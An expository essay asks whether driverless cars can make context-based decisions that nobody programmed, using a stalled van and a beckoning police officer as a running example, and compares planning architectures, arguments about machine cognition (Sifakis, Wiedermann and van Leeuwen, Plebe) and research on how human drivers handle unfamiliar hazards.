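# Whether driverless cars can make context-based decisions that were not programmed, and how this compares with human cognition

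## What does it mean for a car to make a decision nobody programmed?

A driverless car does all of its own driving using sensors, computers and software, which engineers together call an automated driving system. Engineers can write instructions in advance for a red light or a slower car ahead, but nobody can list everything that happens on a road, so the car must sometimes act without an instruction written for the situation. Billington (2018), in *The role of artificial intelligence in autonomous vehicle development*, described the hope that AI systems would one day decide every manoeuvre themselves, so that developers would not have to write code for every possible situation. Lothar Baum, an engineering director at the car-parts maker Bosch, was doubtful. He said in the article that people do not drive by explicit rules alone, and that "gut feeling cannot be engineered into a system."

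The word "programmed" is ambiguous in this debate, but a hypothetical case can help clarify it. A driverless car is on a road with one lane each way and a solid line down the middle. A stalled delivery van blocks its lane, so the car can pass only by crossing the line. The oncoming lane is clear. Some minutes later, a police officer arrives, stands beside the van and waves the waiting traffic across. No engineer wrote an instruction for this van on this street. Whether the car makes an unprogrammed decision when it pulls out depends on the internal process that led it to do so.

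### From sensors to steering

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, divides driving by timescale. Operational functions, such as steering to stay in the lane or braking for a sudden hazard, take milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic or overtaking, take seconds. Getting past the van is a tactical function. Choosing a destination is not part of the driving task.

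The traditional design is a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply data, which the perception module turns into a list of objects with positions and speeds, along with an outline of the drivable surface. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, for example that the van will stay put and a cyclist behind it will move out. Planning chooses what the car will do, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say this design gives each module a clear objective and lets engineers trace failures, but that one module can discard information the next one needs. Perception might report the van as "vehicle, speed zero" and omit the hazard lights and the driver standing on the pavement with a phone,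 the details that distinguish a broken-down van from one waiting in traffic.

The planner's output is a trajectory, a path and speeds for the next few seconds. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, gives an example from work with UniAD, a research model that learns to plan from recorded human driving. In every cycle the planner receives the detected objects with six-second forecasts, the drivable area, the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and a navigation command (left, right or straight). Its decision is a list of six points, (x₁, y₁) to (x₆, y₆), spaced half a second apart over three seconds, and a controller steers through them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, list other formats: a speed v(t) and a curvature κ(t) as continuous functions of time, direct values for steering,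 throttle and brake, or words. Apart from the words, none of these has an entry for "overtake the van" or "disregard the line", so an observer has to work out from the numbers that the car did so.

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. The term comes from the engineering standard SAE J3016, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The European Commission's regulation requires a car to recognise conditions including rain and snow, fog, light, the time of day, lane markings and the category of road. When the car reaches the edge of its domain, it must enter a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

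A car's domain limits where and when it drives, but does much less to limit what it will meet there. A stalled van on a dry city street at noon falls well inside the domain of any car built for city streets. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists temporary traffic controls and unfamiliar construction zones as places where current systems falter, and these also fall well inside that domain. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are individually rare but collectively common. A fleet that drives enough miles meets some of them every day.

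### Four ways to build the part that chooses

Engineers write the options, constraints and scoring for a rule-based planner. One of the simplest is the Intelligent Driver Model, which *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. A car that used only this model would pull up behind the van and stay there. More elaborate planners search for a path. The most successful of the sixteen planners that Look built and tested in realistic simulation works in two stages. It first lays a grid over the drivable area, blocks the parts occupied by stationary obstacles, and looks for a path of short arcs that the car can physically steer. It then optimises the controls over the next three seconds, starting from several guesses (the path itself, copies shifted to the left and right, and a braking profile), and returns the best-scoring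 result that avoids a collision.

A learned planner chooses actions using a model trained on driving data or in simulation, either by imitating people or by trial and reward. Engineers choose the data and the training objective, but they do not write the resulting preferences, which are stored in a large set of numerical parameters.

An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a trajectory or controls within a single trained network. Despite the name, recent designs still have distinct parts. UniAD, for example, detects objects, tracks them, draws a map and forecasts motion. Guan and colleagues call such systems end-to-end because training ties all these parts to the final driving plan.

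A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a language model, and it can produce written reasoning as well as a trajectory. Such a model has to reason and act at the same time, so some developers split the work, using a slower language model to guide a faster planner. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, describes its architecture as "thinking fast and slow", with rapid sensor fusion for real-time control and a vision-language model for reasoning about complex and rare scenes.

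### Four senses of "not programmed"

A planner can find a manoeuvre that nobody programmed by searching for a path that minimises a cost function written by engineers. In one of Look's simulated scenes, a car stands still 20 metres ahead. UniAD's learned planner kept going and hit it after four seconds. The two-stage textbook planner, using the same perception output, went round it on the left. Its code contains no instruction to pass on the left at that spot. The manoeuvre resulted from cost terms for comfort, speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and departure from the drivable area. Look mentions no term for crossing a solid line, so the planner was not weighing a traffic rule against the circumstances. Search can also produce manoeuvres that the engineers don't want. On nuPlan, another simulated benchmark, Look's planners found paths that cut corners through the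 oncoming lane, which lowered their scores.

This is the easiest of the four senses to confirm. Engineers can log the score of each candidate action, check that the car chose the one with the best score, then change one weight and see whether the choice shifts as they calculated it would.

A learned planner may have trained on thousands of recordings in which people steered round stopped vehicles. Faced with the van, it blends these examples, producing a trajectory that lies somewhere among them but matches none exactly. To show this, a tester has to establish that the plan responds to the van at all, which is difficult. The usual quick test, called open-loop, compares the model's plan with what a human driver did in a recording. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that simple networks given only the car's own state, with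 no view of the road, did about as well on this test as sophisticated models that process the whole scene. In the results that Look collected, one small network of this kind had an average error of 0.35 metres, against roughly 0.65 metres for UniAD. People mostly carry on doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a model that predicts this can score well without responding to anything on the road.

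Closed-loop tests, in which the model's actions change what it meets next, are better evidence, as are tests that alter the scene. If the van is moved half a metre to the left, the car's trajectory should shift too, and if the van is removed, the car should stay in its lane. The most direct test, and the most expensive, is to retrain the model without the recordings of people passing stopped vehicles and see whether the manoeuvre disappears.

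A decision can also be unprogrammed in the sense of *novelty*, where the car responds well to a situation unlike its training data (out of distribution), such as the van lying on its side in a spreading pool of milk. A convincing demonstration needs an account of what the training data held, a closed-loop test on scenes with no near neighbour in those data, and enough such scenes to rule out luck. The right response should also differ from the car's default, because a car that brakes for anything odd will pass many of these tests, and an engineer could easily program that rule. The test should be closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affect what it faces next, partly because errors can compound. Guan and colleagues explain that this happens when a learned policy strays from its human examples and enters states that are rare in the training data.

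Language models complicate the bookkeeping. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes may be physically clear, yet the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo trained that model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, and counts on Gemini's broad knowledge of the world for just such scenes. Burning vehicles may be almost absent from a company's driving logs and still be familiar to a model that has taken in a great deal of text and many pictures about fire. A claim of novelty therefore has to say which training data it means. (Waymo's example also describes what the component can do. It gives no figure for how often it does it.)

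In an *exception*, the car gives up its current goal, or sets aside a traffic rule it would otherwise follow, because the context calls for it. Turning round at the fire changes the goal. Crossing the solid line to pass the van sets aside a rule, but only if the car would otherwise follow it. One successful pass can't show that, but comparing two scenes with the same street, line and gap in traffic can. In one, the van has broken down, and in the other it is waiting behind a queue at a red light. Only a car that crosses in the first scene and waits in the second provides evidence of an exception, because one that crosses in both has ignored the line and one that waits in both has missed the breakdown.

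Look's planners use a rule of thumb in place of such judgement. They mark most stationary vehicles on the grid as obstacles and plan a path around them. They leave out a stopped vehicle that is centred in the lane and aligned with it, since it may only be waiting in traffic, and the later stage that sets speed and sideways shifts has to deal with it. The rule is sensible enough, but a stalled delivery van may be in the same position.

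### Which sense the van and the officer call for

The law often allows a driver to cross a solid line to pass a stopped van, though drivers tend to think of the line as absolute. *Road markings*, the British government's guidance, forbids crossing double white lines when the nearer one is continuous, except to turn into a side road or property, to pass a stationary vehicle blocking the lane, or to overtake a cycle, a horse or a road works vehicle moving at no more than 10 mph. If engineers write that exception into a rule-based planner, the car can search for the best safe path around the van without breaking any rule. It still has to determine whether the van is blocking the lane or only queuing in it.

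If the engineers instead prohibited crossing the line outright, passing the van would require an exception, which a planner that treats the line as a hard constraint cannot make. The car will wait for the van to move or for a person to help. A learned planner that has seen many people pass stopped vans may go round by blending those examples, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a rule about lines. Someone watching from the pavement would see the car take the same path in each successful case and could not tell how the planner had produced it.

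Writing down the exceptions is a reasonable strategy up to a point, but it gets harder with each one added. Yu and colleagues cite the growing tangle of rules and exceptions as one reason rule-based systems scale poorly to open roads.

Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty, road users must comply with road markings, but the instructions of an authorised official directing traffic take precedence over markings, signs, lights and traffic regulations. An engineer could put that order of priority into a few lines of code, but recognising the instructions is hard. The treaty recommends that national law include three signals, all of which tell traffic to stop: a raised arm, an outstretched arm and a swinging red light. The list does not include the beckoning wave that would send a car over a solid line, and officers perform that wave in different ways.

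In the officer version, the car has to recognize the officer's signal to make the exception, and it will usually do so by combining examples it has learned. If the officer beckons with a clipboard or from the window of a patrol car, the car may also have to respond to something new. In the matched version, the van's driver makes the same gesture. The driver has no legal authority over the line, so the car should treat the wave as a courtesy from someone who may not have checked for oncoming traffic.

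The European Commission's rules already require an automated driving system to detect and respond appropriately to law enforcement agents and to obey local traffic rules. A UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human, according to UN News (2026). Neither rule specifies how the car should do this. One proposal for guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would accept handing control to a "fallback user", a person who stands ready to drive, as an appropriate response to an officer's instructions. Under that proposal, a car could comply by handing over control whenever it detected a uniformed officer, without interpreting the officer's wave.

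## Does a driverless car need cognition comparable to a human's?

A car that hands over control whenever it detects a police officer relies on a person's judgement to get past the van. Many engineers and philosophers think that a car with nobody on board to ask would need such judgement of its own. Scientific American's *Crash Course*, an early popular article on the subject, described driverless cars as "cognitive toddlers" that had plenty of sensors but lacked "a mind". Francis Govers, a designer of unmanned military vehicles, said in the article that a car can drive over a speed bump but should not drive over a dog of about the same size and shape, so it has to understand its surroundings as well as detect objects.

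The same article listed obeying traffic signs and identifying pedestrians among the things cars could not yet do. Cars now do both, though few people would say they have minds as a result. The claim must be stated more precisely before anyone can test it.

### Three readings of the claim

"Comparable" can refer to results, to mental functions or to the workings of the brain. On the *outcome* reading, a car has to achieve what a competent human driver achieves, by any means. It has to pass the broken-down van without hitting anyone, wait behind a van that is only queuing and obey the officer. On the *function* reading, the car has to perform the same mental tasks as the driver, such as recognising a breakdown, predicting what oncoming traffic will do and weighing the solid line against the need to move on. It may use different machinery for them. On the *mechanism* reading, the car has to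 perform these tasks the way the brain does.

Each reading of "comparable" calls for different evidence. Observers can check outcomes from the roadside if they watch enough cars encounter enough vans. To check functions, they have to change the scene and compare the responses, or inspect the software. To check mechanisms, they also need a theory of how the brain drives. A car could match human results without sharing any of the brain's mechanisms, so showing that cars must drive as well as people does not by itself show that they must think like people.

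### What a driving test leaves out

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, defends a version of the function reading with an example about licensing. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, supposes that an AI driving system has passed the standard test for human drivers, and asks whether that is enough to let it drive. He says it is not, for the following reasons:

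1. A driving test samples only a few of the situations that a driver will meet.
2. People accept the result for human drivers because they assume that anyone who passes also has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of other drivers' intentions and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances.
3. An AI that passes has shown only that its outputs match those of a competent driver under controlled conditions.
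4. The pass therefore gives little reason to trust the AI in situations that the test left out.
5. Evaluators need to assess its knowledge and reasoning as well as its behaviour.

Sifakis uses the term "cognitive properties" for what evaluators would look for inside the car. They include whether its decisions respect the rules that apply to it, and whether it chooses among its goals rationally. Suppose that a car *x* performs a forbidden action *a*, such as running a red light. Sifakis distinguishes two cases:

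- does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)): the car acts although it knows that the action is forbidden.
- does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a)): the car acts without knowing that the action is forbidden.

Here "knows" means only that the car has stored the statement, which may be false. If the solid line does forbid passing the van, a car that crosses the line could fit either formula.

Sifakis cites the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, to show that correct behaviour is possible without understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese, and the replies convince people outside that the person understands the language. If Searle is right, correct answers do not prove understanding. But a car that drove as well as the person in the room answers questions would fully satisfy the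 outcome reading, so the thought experiment cannot show that a car needs understanding. Sifakis must also assume that driving well in untested situations requires knowledge and reasoning.

That premise is plausible for people, and his argument does show that a human driving test provides too little evidence to license a machine. But evaluators may not need to look inside the car, because they could ask for far more evidence of the same kind, from thousands of test scenarios and millions of miles. A fleet can also supply evidence that no individual driver can, because if every car runs the same software, evaluators can learn something about all of them from each mile that one drives.

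Sifakis replies that testers have no good way of knowing how much their tests cover. With ordinary software they can measure what share of the code a test has exercised, but no comparable measure exists for the situations that matter to a neural network. Testers usually choose hard cases instead and assume that a car which handles them will handle easier ones. Sifakis reports that he, Li, Yan and Zhang tested four open autopilots in simulation and found that success in a difficult situation did not guarantee success when they made it easier, for instance by removing some of the surrounding vehicles.

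This finding seriously weakens any inference from a few impressive tests, though four open autopilots may not represent the systems in commercial fleets. It also complicates Sifakis's own position, because he and his colleagues discovered the inconsistency by watching what the autopilots did, without inspecting their internal knowledge. Behaviour can evidently refute a claim that a car is rational, even if it can't prove one.

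### A failure rate that people would not meet

Sifakis wants safety-critical autonomous systems to have failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Test driving alone could hardly demonstrate this, because evaluators would need about 300 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). At an average of 30 mph, that is about 9 billion miles.

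Sifakis's limit is a good reason to want evidence beyond road miles, but human drivers don't meet it. *Mental Imagery for Intelligent Vehicles*, a 2019 conference paper by Plebe, Donà and colleagues, cites a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving. At 30 mph, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about thirty times the limit, and it excludes every failure that killed nobody. Human drivers exceed the limit despite having all the knowledge on Sifakis's list, so a car with cognition exactly like theirs would presumably exceed it too.

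The number comes from the engineering of critical systems. Sifakis had made a similar comparison in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), an earlier paper with David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Sifakis and Harel gave 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of flight as the level of confidence engineers achieve for aeroplanes, and thought engineers were unlikely to match it for autonomous systems. They recommended limiting the ambition for total autonomy and dividing the work between people and machines. They also noted that companies can change critical software over the air. This weakens the case for relying on a fleet's record, because evaluators must reassess after each large change how much of the old record still applies.

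Sifakis writes that another reason to trust human drivers is that they are liable for what they do. It "does not make sense to put a machine in jail", he writes, so responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that develop and operate it. This argument is sound, but it has little to do with cognition. A court can hold a company liable for a car that understands nothing, and giving a car a perfect copy of a human driver's reasoning would not make it useful to punish the car.

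### A design that lets evaluators see what the car knows

The agent architecture that Sifakis proposes would give evaluators the access that his argument demands. At its centre is a knowledge base, a long-term memory that holds the car's goals, its abilities, the rules and values that apply to it, and the conditions it needs to keep running. Three modules use and update this memory:

- The perception module turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings and checks that the description makes sense.
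- The reactive module predicts how the scene might develop under each action open to the car, chooses a plan, carries out the first action and starts again.
- The proactive module watches over the car itself. If the battery falls below 15%, for example, it lists the available charging stations and picks one.

In this scheme, the stalled van is a physical constraint because no car can drive through it, while the solid line is a norm, which a car can break. Avoiding collisions is an "invariant" goal that always applies, and getting past the van is a "transient" goal that the car drops afterwards. If the car crosses the line where the law forbids it, the decision reflects the car's priorities and the prohibition still stands. An inspector could read the relevant entries to tell whether the car made a deliberate exception or lacked information about the line.

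This design belongs to the function reading, and Sifakis says it approximates human behaviour "in functional terms". It is a conceptual model, not a working car. He acknowledges that the knowledge base could be wrong and that the car might not obey the norms in it. Prediction is also hard, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead the car looks. Perception is a more basic difficulty. A neural network would probably write many of the memory's entries about the scene, and an inspector who found "van, broken down" there couldn't tell from the entry whether the network had good grounds for it.

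The 2023 paper divides the same work into five functions: perception, reflection (building a model of the surroundings), goal management, planning and knowledge management. Knowledge management includes forming new concepts and goals for situations that nobody foresaw at design time, which comes close to making a decision that nobody programmed. Sifakis and Harel also suggested a test, the "replacement game", in which a machine replaces a person within a large organisation and passes if a human tester cannot detect the change. The test is based only on behaviour, so it fits the outcome reading. By Sifakis's later argument, passing it would not be enough.

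Sifakis and Harel argue for these functions largely by appealing to human common sense. They cite a report that an autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. People don't make this mistake, they argue, because they know traffic lights are not in the sky. People also recognise a stop sign half covered in snow by checking what they see against what they know of a sign's size, colour and position, whereas a neural network has to train on signs in every kind of weather.

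The moon example shows that a car should check what it perceives against what it already knows, but not that it needs a person's common sense to do so, since a map of the traffic lights on its route would have caught the same error. The case for broader knowledge is stronger for mistakes about things a map doesn't include, such as a van. Sifakis and Harel thought that giving machines such knowledge was probably the hardest problem, and they pointed to machines' poor progress in analysing ordinary language. They submitted the paper in April 2022, and large language models have since made that evidence out of date.

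### Consciousness and understanding as engineering terms

In *Autonomous Vehicles that Cooperate and Understand*, a report from Utrecht University, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2021) view driverless cars as cognitive machines. They postulate that a car must have "minimal machine consciousness", the support of a smart roadside infrastructure, and "machine understanding".

The definitions of these terms come from control engineering, although the terms suggest a car with a mind like ours. A car is minimally conscious if it has complete knowledge of its own state and its sensor data, monitors how well its sensors and motors are working, acts in a way that this information determines, and makes its state available to all its modules. It can meet this definition without feeling anything. The "machine emotions" in the report are signals about how well the sensors and motors are working.

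The definition of understanding refers to a theory *E*, which describes the objects around the car, predicts their movements over a fraction of a second and sets out rules for computing a safe trajectory. For each traffic situation *s* and each internal state *q* of the car, *E* lists the adequate behaviours, *E*(*s*, *q*). The car understands traffic by means of *E* if and only if its behaviour falls within *E*(*s*, *q*) for every *s* and every *q*. Under this definition, a car that stops behind every stationary van would understand vans fully if *E* lists stopping as an adequate behaviour. Sifakis would call this good behaviour but would still want to know what produced it.

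Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also outline a proof that their car will eventually reach its destination safely. It rests on three assumptions: the car fully understands its mission in the sense just given, all other road users obey the traffic regulations, and the car's sensory networks recognise every object around it. These assumptions exclude most of what makes driving difficult. The proof does not cover a pedestrian who crosses against the lights or an object that the car fails to recognise. The car can handle an officer who beckons from the window of a patrol car only if *E* already prescribes a response, so someone must have foreseen the case.

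The paper predicts that its design will handle rare situations better than neural networks do, because it computes and verifies a safe trajectory afresh each time. But the design still relies on neural networks trained on labelled images to categorise objects, and these can misclassify a rare object before the verified part of the system starts. The paper also argues that consciousness is *necessary* for understanding, but the argument shows only that a car can't behave correctly without the information on which correct behaviour depends. This supports part of the function reading, that a car has to keep track of itself and its surroundings, but not the mechanism reading.

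### Borrowing from the brain

Plebe and colleagues note that people learn to drive well, and they propose to build on neuroscientists' theories of how the brain does it. One theory holds that thinking is essentially simulated interaction with the environment. For example, imagining turning a wheel activates some of the same brain areas as actually turning one. Another theory, by the neuroscientists Kaspar Meyer and Antonio Damasio, describes "convergence-divergence zones". When someone recognises an object, signals from many areas of the brain converge on a zone that records which features occurred together. When the person later imagines the object, signals spread back out from the zone and approximately recreate the original pattern.

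Plebe and colleagues likened this to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a small internal code and tries to rebuild the image from it. They trained one on computer-generated pictures of traffic, using a set of 100,000 with a tenth kept for validation, and it learned to reproduce them with little error. A second network used the same compression stage but produced maps of two "concepts", cars and lanes. The researchers planned a further level that would link images to steering and acceleration, but had not fully developed it.

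The researchers acknowledge that their networks differ from the brain. The brain uses the same groups of neurons for recognition and imagination, while the autoencoder uses one stack of layers to compress and another to rebuild. The networks also reproduced the present scene but did not generate a future one, and imagining the future is the part of mental imagery that a driver would find most useful.

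The wider argument also has a gap. People drive well, which shows that the brain's mechanisms are sufficient for good driving, but not that they are necessary. To support the claim that driverless cars need such mechanisms, researchers would have to train a brain-like car and a conventional one on the same data and find that the brain-like car drove better, ideally because of the features it shared with the brain. Networks that reconstruct pictures but do not choose trajectories cannot provide that evidence. Plebe and colleagues make the weaker claim that the brain can inspire designs that are more robust and easier for engineers to understand.

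### Which parts of driving call for thought

Cognition ranges from keeping in lane to guessing what a stranger intends, and a car may need only some of it. In their survey, Yu and colleagues sort driving tasks into three levels. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the van.

| Level | What the car does | Example | With the stalled van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Perceives objects and operates the steering, throttle and brakes | Recognising a traffic signal | Detects the van and the solid line |
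| Egocentric reasoning | Reacts to other road users and plans manoeuvres from positions and movements | Braking behind a slowing car, or parking | Finds a path round the van and a gap in the traffic |
| Social-cognitive | Uses common sense, traffic law and other people's intentions | Slowing for a ball because a child may follow it | Works out that the van has broken down and that the officer's signal overrides the line |

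The survey describes the problems at the social-cognitive level as "largely unsolved": handling rare situations, complying with the law, and taking part in the "social game" in which road users signal their intentions through small changes of speed and distance. Yu and colleagues argue that more data will not solve the problem of rare situations, because nobody can collect every case in advance and pattern-matching systems are brittle in new ones. They propose using large language models to make reasoning the core of the whole system. They want the car to reproduce the function of human reasoning but not its mechanism, and say explicitly that these models work in a fundamentally different way from human cognition but can simulate deliberate thought.

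An engineer could write a rule that slows a car for any ball in the road, and the car would behave as if it had reasoned that a child might follow. A car that could reason would behave differently only when it met something the rule doesn't mention, such as a frisbee or a runaway scooter. The importance of reasoning therefore depends on how common such variations are and how badly cars without it handle them, and only tests can settle either point.

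Yu and colleagues probably overstate how much of the social-cognitive level a car must master before it can drive alone. They place current systems at levels 2 and 3 of the six-level SAE automation scale, which still rely on a human driver, and treat the social-cognitive level as the critical barrier to SAE level 4, where a car drives itself within set areas. But Waymo's taxis already carry passengers with no driver. Either Waymo has solved more of the social-cognitive level than Yu and colleagues acknowledge, or a car can manage without much of it inside a limited domain, especially if people can help it remotely.

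*Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic vehicles" and separates driving from wider kinds of intelligence. It defines autonomy as the ability to carry out tasks under internal rules without outside control, and agency as the ability to interpret goals and find other ways to pursue them. Its five levels of agency start at level 0 with basic cruise control. A level 1 car adapts to traffic and weather, and a level 2 car can act on a request such as "take me to a quiet place". At level 3, the car discusses unclear goals with its passengers and explains its plans, and at level 4 it handles ethical dilemmas and forms goals of its own within limits. If a passenger had a heart attack and stopped responding, a car with high agency would infer the emergency and call for outside help.

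The two scales are independent, so a car with a human driver can have high agency and a fully driverless one can have very little. The paper presents the levels as an illustration, not an experimental result, and warns that higher levels are not always better. The distinction still narrows the claim about human-like cognition, because much of what people admire in a good taxi driver, such as noticing that a passenger is ill, is part of looking after people and is not needed for driving. Some cases, such as turning round at a burning vehicle, require both driving skill and agency.

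### The case for driving without a human mind

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, said in an interview for *Humanizing Autonomy* (Calem, 2017) that driving does not really tax the human brain, which then works more like a reptile's. He thought driving involved much less conscious reasoning than people suppose and "basically none of the verbal reasoning", except when a driver reads a map or listens to directions.

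This is a fair objection to the view that a car must reason in words because people do. It doesn't show that driving needs little cognition, since people do much of their thinking without words. The simulation that Plebe and colleagues describe would be an example, and few drivers could explain how they judge a gap in traffic. Togelius was also talking about driving in general. People may think differently when they meet something as odd as a van, a solid line and a waving officer, and a car that can manage only routine driving will stop in that situation.

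Another objection is that a car may reach human levels of safety by different means. Plebe and colleagues observe that inattention, alcohol, tiredness and drugs cause the vast majority of human accidents and would not affect a machine. Although Wiedermann and van Leeuwen emphasise cognition, they also want roadside equipment to alert a car to vehicles round the corner and people about to step into the road, which a driver's senses could not detect. A car with these advantages could understand unusual situations less well than a person does and still crash less often overall.

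This objection succeeds if the outcome reading concerns only the total number of crashes, and whether cars have reached that point has to be checked against road records. But people may expect more of a driver than few crashes. A car that rarely crashes might still fail in simple situations that any person would handle, or obstruct other road users. Sifakis cites a case in which driverless cars blocked an intersection for hours, each following its own logic. Regulators who count only collisions would miss this failure, so the outcomes a car has to match need to be defined carefully.

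Finally, some developers expect a large enough model with enough training data to develop common sense and the ability to reason, without engineers having to build these functions one by one. Sifakis, who describes this view in order to criticise it, calls it a "technically unfounded gamble" that also suits companies able to spend billions on computing. He cites a personal communication for this judgement. Yu and colleagues are more favourable, and say that training on large amounts of data has already given language models powerful reasoning abilities.

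Sifakis prefers to combine learning with explicit symbols and rules. He also considers a third approach, in which a car learns an internal model of how the world changes, but objects that predicting what will happen does not determine what the car *should* do. For example, even a perfect forecast of the oncoming traffic would not settle whether the officer's wave takes priority over the solid line.

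Sifakis and the supporters of scale agree that a car needs some reasoning but disagree about how it should acquire it. Their dispute is therefore within the function reading. If the supporters of scale are right, engineers could obtain the functions without designing an architecture like Sifakis's. Evaluators would still have to find out what knowledge the car uses, though, and a large set of numerical parameters is much harder to read than a knowledge base.

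## How do human drivers deal with a situation they have not met before?

Most people get past without trouble the first time an officer beckons them around a stalled van, although no driving lesson covered that situation. Psychologists usually explain this by dividing driving into layers. Some layers are almost automatic, which leaves the driver's attention free for whatever is unfamiliar.

### Layers of control

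In 1985, the Dutch psychologist John Michon proposed the best-known division of driving into levels. At the strategic level, a driver chooses a destination, a route and a time to leave. Below it are a tactical level, which includes overtaking, and an operational level, which includes steering, much as in the European Commission's regulation. The levels affect each other. A plan to turn left determines which lane a driver picks, and a blocked lane can make the driver give up the route.

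Michon's levels describe what a driver has to do. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied technicians and plant operators, described in 1983 how people control their actions:

- Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs little attention, such as holding a lane.
- Rule-based behaviour begins when a person recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored procedure, such as "broken-down vehicle, so check for oncoming traffic and go round".
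- Knowledge-based behaviour takes over when no stored procedure fits. The person works out what is happening from general knowledge, considers where each action would lead, and picks one that serves the goal.

Different people can use different kinds of control for the same task. Changing gear is an operational task that an experienced driver performs by skill, but a learner has to think it through.

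A new situation therefore requires knowledge-based behaviour, at whichever of Michon's levels it arises. If the van is lying on its side in a pool of milk, a driver can reason that the road will be slippery, that someone may be hurt in the cab and that an ambulance may need the space. Such reasoning is slow, and when an oncoming car swerves over the line, the driver may have only a second or two. The driver will then probably use a practised response such as hard braking, whether or not it suits the situation. Drivers can often gain time by slowing down early, a habit that helps in many situations they were never taught about.

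Both schemes are better at classifying behaviour than at predicting it. They don't specify how long a driver will take to respond or which way the driver will steer, so researchers have turned to experiments and computer models.

### Expecting trouble

Drivers respond faster to hazards they expect. When two cars approach a red light, the driver behind expects the one in front to brake and may already be slowing when its brake lights come on. On an open road, the driver behind does not expect the brake lights. In an influential review in 2000, Marc Green put the typical response time at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters the driver's path.

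Later work showed that these times depend heavily on the situation. Johan Engström, now a researcher at Waymo, pooled experiments in which the car in front braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across experiments, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of that variation. People responded sooner when they followed more closely. A single "human reaction time" is therefore a poor standard for a driverless car.

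Ziraldo and colleagues tested responses to a less predictable hazard in a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reuses its data. Each of the 52 participants approached a junction on a green light, and a car on the road to the right turned into their lane without giving way. In one version, the car waited at the stop line, then pulled out when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other, it never stopped and was due to cross the line when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the junction.

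Schumann and colleagues used only each participant's first encounter, 26 for each version. Most people avoided the car that had been waiting, but many hit the one that never stopped. Each participant faced three such conflicts, and response times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition, which suggests that people had begun to anticipate the hazard after only one or two examples. The effect may be weaker on real roads, because someone who has just met a dangerous driver in a simulator has good reason to expect another.

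### Reading another driver's intentions

Anticipation also depends on judging what other people are about to do. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, studied this in a simulator at the University of Leeds. An oncoming, computer-controlled car unexpectedly steered towards the participant's lane at one of three angles, and 21 or 22 people faced each version:

- At a steep angle, the car cut across in front of the participant, and most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane.
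- At a shallow angle, it only partly entered the lane, and people typically escaped by steering towards the shoulder.
- At a medium angle, it headed straight for the participant, and the majority collided with it.

When the oncoming car began to steer, the time to collision was the same in all three versions, so urgency cannot explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues attribute the collisions to uncertainty, because at the medium angle people could not tell which side would be clear.

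Participants took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer after the other car began its manoeuvre, much longer than any of Green's times. They were probably waiting to see where that car would go. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which combines simulator data with recordings of everyday driving, calls this pattern "stimulus–wait–response". Waiting can be sensible, because a driver who immediately swerves into the opposite lane may hit the oncoming car as it returns to that lane.

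The experiment tested how people read a car's movement, but not how they read a face or a gesture, as a driver would need to do to understand the officer beside the van.

### How ReD simulates a driver

Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and Waymo built a computer model to reproduce responses like these, and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Waymo calls the model ReD, short for "Reference Driver", meaning a model of how a careful and competent human would respond. Waymo compares its cars with ReD to assess how well they avoid crashes.

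Waymo's earlier model, NIEON ("non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict"), estimated when an attentive driver would begin to respond to a threat. In its practical version, people marked by hand when events became surprising. ReD doesn't need this marking and also simulates how the driver brakes and steers. Waymo expects ReD to be more accurate than NIEON, according to the news report *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

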